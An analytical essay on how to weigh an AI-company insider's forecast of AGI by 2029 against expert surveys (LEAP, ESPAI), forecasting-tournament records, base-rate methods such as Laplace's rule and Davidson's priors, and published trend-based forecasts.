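A forecast that stays twenty years ahead for decades suggests that forecasters aren't responding to events. AI Impacts made this point but added that an unchanging wait can be reasonable. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median wait never gets shorter, and a chance of about 3.4% a year gives a median of twenty years. Someone who believed this in 1956 and saw no AGI by 1976 should still have said twenty years. By 2026, though, they should have some doubts, because at that rate the chance of seventy years without AGI is 0.5^(70/20), or about 9%. This is moderate evidence that 3.4% was too high for most of the period, and it would be no stronger if a thousand people had shared the belief.

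Even if past forecasters ignored the evidence completely and always made the same forecast, their record wouldn't be evidence that AGI is either near or far. A sceptic who cites it as a reason to expect a long wait is reading too much into it.

Recent forecasts have moved. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast in the largest survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes forecasts shortening after the first reasoning models appeared, then lengthening in the second half of 2025 until they were longer than before. Large swings in both directions could mean that forecasters were following the evidence closely or following each other. The old complaint that forecasts never change no longer applies to forecasts in general, but it could still apply to the acquaintance. The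 listener can check by asking what date the acquaintance would have given in 2023. If the answer is 2026, the acquaintance has a habit of predicting that AGI is three years away.

### Whether a three-year forecast belongs in this class

Few of these old forecasts had timelines as short as the acquaintance's. The founders predicted AGI in about twenty years, and even Simon's chess prediction allowed ten. The closest match is the quotation that Minsky disowned. The database contains almost no forecasts of AGI within three years, so it is little help in estimating how often such forecasts come true.

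The early forecasters were also predicting something that nobody knew how to build. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and could take anywhere from five to 500 years. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that takes "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that takes new insight. People can predict fairly well how long grind will take but can hardly predict insight at all.

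The listener should therefore ask whether the acquaintance's forecast requires an idea that no one has had yet. If it does, it belongs with the forecasts of the 1960s, however short it is. If the acquaintance thinks that present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and engineering, the forecast is more like an estimate of when a large project will finish. Such estimates tend to be better, but they also have a poor record, as Kahneman's textbook team found. The acquaintance is also directly involved in the work, and Armstrong and Sotala say that managers are often good at estimating how long projects take if they aren't directly involved.

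Computer chess gives another reason to be cautious about the confidential test results. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field according to which early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. They were wrong about when such a program would arrive and about what it would mean, because Deep Blue could beat Kasparov but do very little else. The acquaintance may have seen an unreleased model pass a test that looks just as decisive. The acquaintance can say, without naming the test, whether a model could pass it and still fall well short of AGI.

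## What expert surveys and forecasting panels say

Old forecasts help little in judging a three-year timeline, so the listener also needs to know what well-informed people expect now. The newest broad survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports on the first waves, covers 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

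### The 2026 panel's date for AGI

The experts' median of 2050 comes from LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The superforecasters' median date, if AGI does come by then, was 2047.

People who quote the 2050 figure often omit its condition, that AGI comes this century. If the chance of that is 80%, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 on a straight line between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. This estimate is rough because it treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both.

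The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The acquaintance's definition is easier to meet because the system only has to match skilled people, it can cost any amount, and the company can keep it secret.

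Secrecy could make a real difference to the AGI date. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which covers LEAP's ninth wave, reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction could delay AGI as LEAP defines it without delaying AGI as the acquaintance defines it.

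The AGI question was also odd, because it asked panellists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen. The institute asked it this way because somebody has to judge when a system meets the definition. But a majority may take a while to agree. Ball and Cotra were already disagreeing in January about whether AGI had arrived. LEAP is also due to run only through 2028, so nobody has arranged to hold the vote that most panellists were predicting. Many of them probably ignored the vote and gave their own date for AGI, but any who took the question literally would have given a later date.

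A similar LEAP question caused confusion in 2025. It asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. This was a mistake for the same reason that forecasting a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving them a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected. The AGI question doesn't have this problem because it asked for a probability.

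The next two waves reported no new AGI date. The later one, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ended on 7 July and covered AI's possible benefits. If AI progress is rapid through 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Many panellists evidently expect a long delay between advances in AI and their effects on the economy. If the acquaintance expects economic upheaval by 2030, some of the disagreement with the panel is about that delay.

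### Thousands of AI authors

While LEAP selects its panellists, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) contacts a wider group of researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports the survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds together. The 2023 round covered six venues and had 2,778 respondents, or 15% of those contacted. The 2022 round covered two venues and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%.

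Because 85% of the invited researchers didn't respond, the sample could easily be unrepresentative. Grace and colleagues paid people to take part, kept the invitations vague about the subject, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which suggests that enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey. But it also means that most respondents gave dates for something they hadn't thought about in depth.

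The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents in 2022 had given 2060. The date had moved by only one year in the six years before 2022, then moved by 13 years in 14 months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Other respondents, who were asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. This makes little sense, because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three survey rounds from 2016 to 2023.

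Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. They point out that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after several others, one of which asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date for the automation of all jobs.

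Both questions include manual work, so neither describes the acquaintance's AGI. A plumber's job counts towards ESPAI's dates but not towards the acquaintance's.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI also asked its questions in two forms. Half the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the event's probability within certain numbers of years. Grace and colleagues calculated that the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

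*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, contains the raw answers. The table gives the median answer to each version.

| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the longest range asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
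| Machines can do every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

All four groups were random samples of the same profession, surveyed in the same month, yet their median answers for the probability of roughly the same event by 2043 ranged from 2% to 50%. A headline such as "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047" leaves out how much the date depends on the wording of the question.

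The effect also applies to the acquaintance. Someone who says "50% by the end of 2029" is giving a year for a set probability, the form that produced the earlier dates in ESPAI. A week later, the listener can ask instead how likely AGI is within three years and within ten. If those answers don't fit the first one, the acquaintance's views are less settled than the 50% forecast made them seem.

### From thousands of answers to one date

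Each ESPAI respondent gave only three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year to produce a single forecast. Adamczewski tried other ways of fitting the curves and combining the probabilities.

Changing the type of curve hardly affected the results, but using the median instead of the mean changed them a lot, especially for early dates. Suppose five experts put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 0%, 1%, 3%, 20% and 70%. Their mean is about 19% and their median is 3%. The mean depends heavily on the one expert who thinks AGI is close, whereas the median would still be 3% if that expert had said 21%.

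Adamczewski also merged the answers about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight. The combined forecast was a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. With the original method and the task question alone, the corresponding years were 2031, 2047 and 2110.

Adamczewski had moderate confidence that merging the two questions was an improvement and very low confidence that the median was better than the mean, and he did not claim that 2073 was the corrected figure. His reanalysis does show that an analyst's defensible choices can move the headline date by 26 years from the same survey answers. It also explains why most people have heard only the earlier date. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, seven gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

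Most usefully, he recommends showing how widely the experts disagree. In the merged data, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. On occupations, many were nearly certain that machines would be able to do every job by 2100, and many others were nearly certain they wouldn't. A median between two such groups may represent almost no one's view. The acquaintance expects AGI much sooner than the typical researcher does, but some published AI researchers would find that forecast unremarkable.

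### How earlier panels did

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but some shorter-term forecasts by similar people can now be checked against outcomes. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports how accurate they were on the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

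Overall, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. On AI, both groups expected much less progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
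| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four results, the specialists' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. These are likelihood ratios, and a combined ratio below 10 to 1 in the specialists' favour is more sensible than their product, which is about 65 to 1. Multiplying them would be valid only if the results were independent, but the same rapid progress in language models lay behind all four.

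Even that may overstate the specialists' skill, because climate technology specialists were also more optimistic than the superforecasters and did worse as a result. The climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply expect their own field to advance quickly, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. An AI company's employee could easily have the same habit.

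The tournament also tested two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than these methods. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, so the result may not carry over to AI. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one who beats five in six of the others. This is the best reason to prefer a panel's median to any one person's date, including the acquaintance's. But a median cancels errors only when people err in different directions, and nearly everyone erred in the same direction on AI.

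In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks. The institute didn't report the same test for AGI dates, but the finding is a reason not to trust someone's date for AGI just because they predicted benchmark results well.

One of the tournament's questions about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

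### How quickly a survey goes stale

One forecast in LEAP's eighth wave went out of date almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what the record 80% time horizon for AI models would be at the end of 2026. METR defines this horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

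On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days the record had passed the public's forecast for the year and covered more than four fifths of the rise that experts expected by December. The true pace was slower than this suggests, because a model exists for some time before anyone publishes its score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements can come well after a model's release and that METR skips some models.

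In their longer forecast, the experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour time horizon by 2030. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours during 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter more doublings, so reaching eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of about three years. It seems more likely that many of the experts answered the two questions separately, without checking that their answers were consistent, than that they had a reason to expect such an abrupt slowdown. If they treated the AGI question the same way, their answer of 2050 may not reflect what they believe about the next few years.

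People who follow these benchmarks for a living have had similar trouble. On 14 January, Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts for 2026. About a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

AI has also advanced faster in mathematics than experts expected. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. It was doing both kinds of mathematics within three years. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI solved one in the autumn of 2026. The forecast wasn't wrong, since 60% means more likely than not, but the solution came little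 more than a year into the 15-year forecast period.

Forecasts sometimes move later. Of 18 tasks that ESPAI asked about in 2016, researchers gave later dates for 15 in newer rounds. Long-range views can also change little while benchmark scores rise quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panellists in summer 2025 and spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

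A survey's age should be counted from the day people answered it. ESPAI's 2047 forecast appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the answers were already two years old then and are more than three years old as of December 2026. LEAP's 2050 forecast is seven months old. Its panellists answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem and before METR found in October that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Nobody knows how much this would have changed their forecasts, but a new survey would probably give a somewhat earlier date, because the main news since May has been of faster progress than the panel expected.

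### Whose median to use

AI researchers know the technology, but they are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but generally aren't AI specialists. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified them, found that they stand out for their habits rather than for insider knowledge. In 2022 they still underestimated AI more than the specialists did.

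Superforecasters have since moved their forecasts earlier. In the tournament, they put the arrival of advanced AI at 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI specialists, only nine of whom answered. In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, and they expected the eight-hour time horizon in 2028, two years before the experts did. The 13-year shift in the superforecasters' date is only approximate because the panels and definitions differ. But superforecasters are supposed to respond to evidence, and on AI they seem to have done so. The listener's choice between the two groups now makes little difference to the forecast date of AGI.

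LEAP's early waves found no clear differences between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would have produced about 20. This is some evidence against the idea that working in the industry makes people expect faster progress. It isn't evidence about frontier companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A survey of those companies' staff couldn't serve as the public evidence to weigh against the acquaintance's forecast, because it would largely repeat what the acquaintance has already said.

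LEAP's figure, with experts and superforecasters taken together, is therefore the best published one for the listener's purpose. It is the newest, its definition is the closest to the acquaintance's, and it includes people outside the acquaintance's circle. ESPAI is more useful for showing that question wording affects forecasts than as a second estimate of the date.

LEAP's median of 2050 shows that the acquaintance's timeline is unusual among informed people, but not how unlikely AGI is by the end of 2029. A median doesn't indicate how much probability falls in the early years, which depends on the experts who expect AGI soon. In LEAP's first waves, a sizeable fraction of the panel expected fast progress, and the experts disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the top quarter gave at least 81% and the bottom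 quarter 30% or less.

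## Setting a starting probability from the outside view

The listener needs the chance of AGI by the end of 2029, but no published survey gives it. The listener can estimate it without the acquaintance's help in three reasonable ways: by counting the years in which AGI has not arrived, by working backwards from the LEAP panel's later dates, or by borrowing from forecasters who publish their models. The estimates range from under 1% to well over 50%.

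### Counting the years without AGI

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace's rule of succession in effect adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, so the chance is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Without the imaginary days, the chance would be 100% even after only three sunrises, which is absurd.

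For AGI, each year is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. If the count starts at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, there have been 70 failures by the end of 2026. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure makes the chance for 2027 one in 72. The chance of three more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 = 71/74

which leaves 3/74, or about 4%, for AGI by the end of 2029.

The start date makes a large difference. After n years without success, the rule gives a 3/(n + 4) chance of success in the next three, so a shorter record of failure means a higher chance. The chance is 10% if serious attempts began only in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's arguably became affordable, and 17% if they began in 2012, when deep learning took off.

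The fullest treatment of this approach is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it starts out far too optimistic. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, while even Herbert Simon's optimistic forecast allowed twenty years.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-year chance based on how long other ambitious projects have taken, and his central value is 1 in 300. The yearly chance then falls slowly with each year of failure, reaching 1 in 370 after 70 years. This makes the chance of AGI in the next three years 3/372, or 0.8%. Seventy years of failure have lowered the yearly chance by only about a fifth, so a sceptic who reaches a figure this low is relying mostly on a starting belief that AGI is very hard to build.

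Counting years also treats 1965 and 2026 as equally good chances to build AGI, although far more people and machines are working on it now. We can instead count what goes into the research. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says the world's available computing power is tripling every year, or doubling nearly five times in three years. If we suppose it has doubled 35 times since 1956, Laplace's rule with doublings as trials gives a 5/41, or 12%, chance of AGI in those three years.

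| What the listener counts | Chance of AGI by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Years since 1956, with Davidson's central first-year chance | 0.8% |
| Years since 1800, roughly the industrial revolution | 1.3% |
| Years since 1956 | 4% |
| Years since 2000 | 10% |
| Doublings of computing power since 1956 (invented count) | 12% |
| Years since 2012 | 17% |

Davidson found the same pattern with more careful inputs. In 2021 his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' working years and 15% when he counted computing power. His overall figure was 8%, and he thought anything from 1% to 18% was plausible. He acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition.

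These methods leave out evidence of how close AI already is to AGI. Davidson listed this as a reason to think his near-term figures were too high, because the best systems of 2021 were far from AGI. In December 2026, the same omission probably makes the figures too low.

### The LEAP panel over three years

The median LEAP expert's answers, 80% for AGI this century and a quarter of that by 2039, imply a 20% chance by the end of 2039, 13 years from now. If the yearly chance is constant, the chance over the next three years is

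1 − 0.8^(3/13) ≈ 0.05

or about 5%.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance is the weakest part of this estimate. The panel's answers suggest the chance rises over time, from about 1.7% a year before 2039 to about 2.6% a year between 2039 and 2050. If it is already rising in the 2030s, the total chance for the next three years is less than 5%.

There are also reasons to go higher. The calculation uses medians, which are barely affected by a minority who expect AGI soon. The panel's answers to another question hint at such a minority. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture or greater. That is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, unless the mean forecast for AGI is well above the median or AI can have that much impact without being AGI. LEAP also defines AGI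 more strictly than the acquaintance does. Five per cent, give or take a few points, is a fair summary of what the panel thought in the spring.

### Forecasters who publish their models

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from AI Futures Project, and they moved much earlier during 2026. In April, the group reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This is a system that a company would rather rely on by itself than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. By November, all of the group's forecasters thought such a system was likely to arrive in 2027.

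Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach the November forecast. They got the third quarter of 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate), mid-2028 by extending the speed-ups that staff report in their own work, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. Their main model gave February 2027 when they restricted it to runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, and a somewhat later date when they added a further restriction.

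These dates depend heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is also quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

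Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they were surprised. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They concluded that AGI is closer than they had thought. But the miss also cost their model some credibility, and the new forecast comes from a repaired version of that model.

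They gave a 35–65% chance of AI beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The acquaintance's AGI is easier to achieve and has two more years to arrive, so they would presumably give it well over 50% on the same assumption.

Others who followed the same news moved less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Barely a year earlier, according to Wiblin, Patel's interviews about what AI still lacked had dominated industry discussion.

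Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what follows from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. They have no bearing on the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. People with long timelines mostly doubt that step, because the data needed to learn other kinds of work may be slow to collect.

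He also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic may simply have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, and one published model implies that doubling it would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. He doesn't believe the staff's own estimates either. If AI really made each researcher seven times faster, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which he translates into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI asked what they would give up to use its newest AI instead of an older model that was already useful.

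Tadepalli's point about other kinds of work matters most here because the acquaintance is predicting AGI, not just faster AI research. It is a good reason to give AI Futures Project's figures much less than full weight, though not to ignore them.

### Which reference class?

People might call any of these methods the outside view, and they might also use the term for a hunch that AGI sounds too much like science fiction to be three years away. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term for this reason. He had heard it applied to extending a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for a supposed bias and distrusting anything weird, among other things. He felt that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. Yet the evidence that the outside view improves forecasts came from reference classes, and he thought the other methods were gaining undeserved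 credibility by sharing the name.

Someone had told Kokotajlo that anyone trying to understand AGI takeoff has to use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one happen. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there were plenty of past cases. He didn't object to reference classes or any other method on his list, but he wanted people to say which one they were using.

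By that standard, using the LEAP figure means deferring to a panel, and AI Futures Project's forecasts rely on trends and models. Davidson's report does use reference classes, and they show how much the choice of class matters. One class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. Davidson lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. If AGI has the same median wait, counted from 1956, his method gives it about a 2% chance of arriving in the next three years. But all 11 succeeded, so the class leaves out projects that never finished. Another class is inventions that changed work as much as AGI would. He thinks these come less than once a century, which implies a chance below 2%.

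Either side can reject these reference classes and choose others. A sceptic can choose past predictions of AGI, all of which have been wrong when their dates came, and an enthusiast can choose AI benchmarks, most of which AI systems have beaten sooner than experts expected. Both records are accurate, but people tend to choose the class that supports what they already believed and then present the result as what history shows.

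This is a serious problem, but it doesn't make base rates useless. In a critical review of Kokotajlo's essay, one reader defended the term "outside view". The reader argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their judgment. Kokotajlo replied that a milder version of his advice, asking people what they mean by the term, was very sensible, but he stood by the original.

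Base rates are better defended as a check on detailed stories. Suppose the acquaintance explains that AI will first automate coding, then experiments, then the choice of research questions, that the gains will carry over to law and medicine, and that enough chips will arrive in time. Each step sounds likely, but if each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 33% chance. AGI could also arrive by a route the story leaves out, so its overall probability could be higher. But if someone's story leads them to 50% when most reference classes lead to less than 5%, they should be able to explain what makes this case so different.

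To avoid cherry-picking a reference class, Davidson suggests listing several, getting an estimate from each and weighting them by how relevant they seem. Kokotajlo objects to combining forecasting methods using intuitive weights, and he is right that the results of forecasting tournaments don't justify this. The listener has little alternative, but can at least write down the classes and weights before calculating the answer, so that anyone who disagrees can see where they differ.

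### What has become public since the spring

One of the most relevant changes since LEAP's experts answered is progress on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the company's previous best model. The panel could have known only about the part of that rise that came before May.

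Todd notes that on benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, which suggests measuring progress in odds. The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index rose 27-fold in 13 months, from about 0.026 to 0.70. At that rate, the score would pass 90% in about ten more months. This is a crude extrapolation, and the projects that AI still fails may be much harder than the ones it has mastered. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that when a model's overall success rate on a set of software tasks is 50%, the model always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

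The index partly addresses Tadepalli's point because it covers work outside AI research. But freelance projects start with a brief and end with a delivery, and many jobs have neither. In a July review, Wiblin described experiments in which AI managers tried to run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and concluded that AI still struggled to run a business.

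The autumn's results in mathematics surprised even people who expected fast progress. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize-type problem by December 2027. AI seems to have done so by September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September. Progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about AGI than it looks, because a computer can often check a proof, and AI learns fastest where success is easy to check.

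At least the conclusions of METR's assessment of Anthropic are public too. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's published record of how fast its base models are improving likewise suggests rapid progress. However, Todd observes that AI has so far had no large effect on economic output or employment, as most forecasters expected.

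To put a number on this, the listener can estimate how likely such a summer and autumn would have been with and without AGI by the end of 2029. If AGI is going to arrive by then, rapid progress in 2026 was very likely, say 90%. If it isn't, 30–45% seems reasonable, because AI could still advance quickly for a while and then stall, or excel only at work that is easy to check. The likelihood ratio is then 2 to 3, which raises the panel's 5% to 10–14%. This one ratio covers all the news, because the same improvements in the underlying models probably explain most of it.

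A listener who skips this step will give the acquaintance credit for public news. Suppose the listener's estimate is still 5% when the acquaintance says that AI can now do a large share of freelance projects and that research at one company is moving twice as fast as before. If the listener treats this as inside information with a likelihood ratio of 3, the estimate rises to 14%. A month later, the listener reads the same facts in METR's report and Anthropic's announcement, applies the ratio again and reaches 32% by counting the same public information twice.

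The listener still has to decide how much weight to give the forecasters with models. A listener who gives them none, because so much of their case depends on one heavily redacted report, stays at 10–14%. One who starts from 14% and gives them a quarter of the weight, taking their chance of AGI by the end of 2029 as 70%, gets about 28%. Most people who have looked at the public evidence with some care could defend a starting probability between 10% and 30%. The acquaintance's estimate from public evidence was 35%, so part of the disagreement does not come from inside information.

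## How much more people inside AI companies know

The acquaintance put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at 35% on public evidence alone and 50% overall, so the confidential evidence raised their estimate by 15 percentage points. Whether an employee is likely to have seen anything that important depends on how much more employees usually know than the public.

### An estimate of 2.5 months

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated this lead in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post that a colleague helped him write. His median guess is that he would value the private information that normally comes with a job at a frontier AI company as much as learning now everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months.

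Shlegeris's estimate compares how much each offer would teach him that helps make AI go well, and timelines are only part of that. He thinks the most important thing employees know is how their company trains its models to be safe, what tends to go wrong and how it responds. Advance knowledge of what models can do comes second, and new algorithms come last. Someone who cares only about the date of AGI would rank these differently and might get a larger or smaller number.

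It is also one person's guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but he would like someone to do a proper survey. He is unusually well connected. He talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time, hears the rumours and occasionally gets what seem to be real leaks. A listener who follows AI through newspapers is further behind company staff than he is, but could close some of that extra gap by reading more.

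Employees see their own company's secrets, but the interesting result may be at a competitor, and companies also keep some projects from their own staff. Shlegeris, an outside researcher, guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and he doesn't. The acquaintance's role matters, because someone in sales may know little more than the listener.

### What insiders learned first

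Shlegeris's best examples of insiders knowing something long before the public are a few years old. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before releasing it. Staff who tried the model before its release knew the next release would be a big improvement. OpenAI then kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. He counts from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*, to the release in September 2024.

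Insiders have also known about research findings early. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text, before DeepMind published them. Knowing them would have helped an outsider predict AI progress. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff also knew well before others that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) on tasks with many steps wouldn't be enough for massive gains. So private evidence can make a timeline longer as well as shorter.

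On other occasions, insiders were as surprised as everyone else. ChatGPT's success seems to have greatly surprised even the people who built it. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most employees of American AI companies expected. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew how to train reasoning models. An employee who can misjudge what rival companies know can easily misjudge what the public knows too, and may think information is secret when it is already public.

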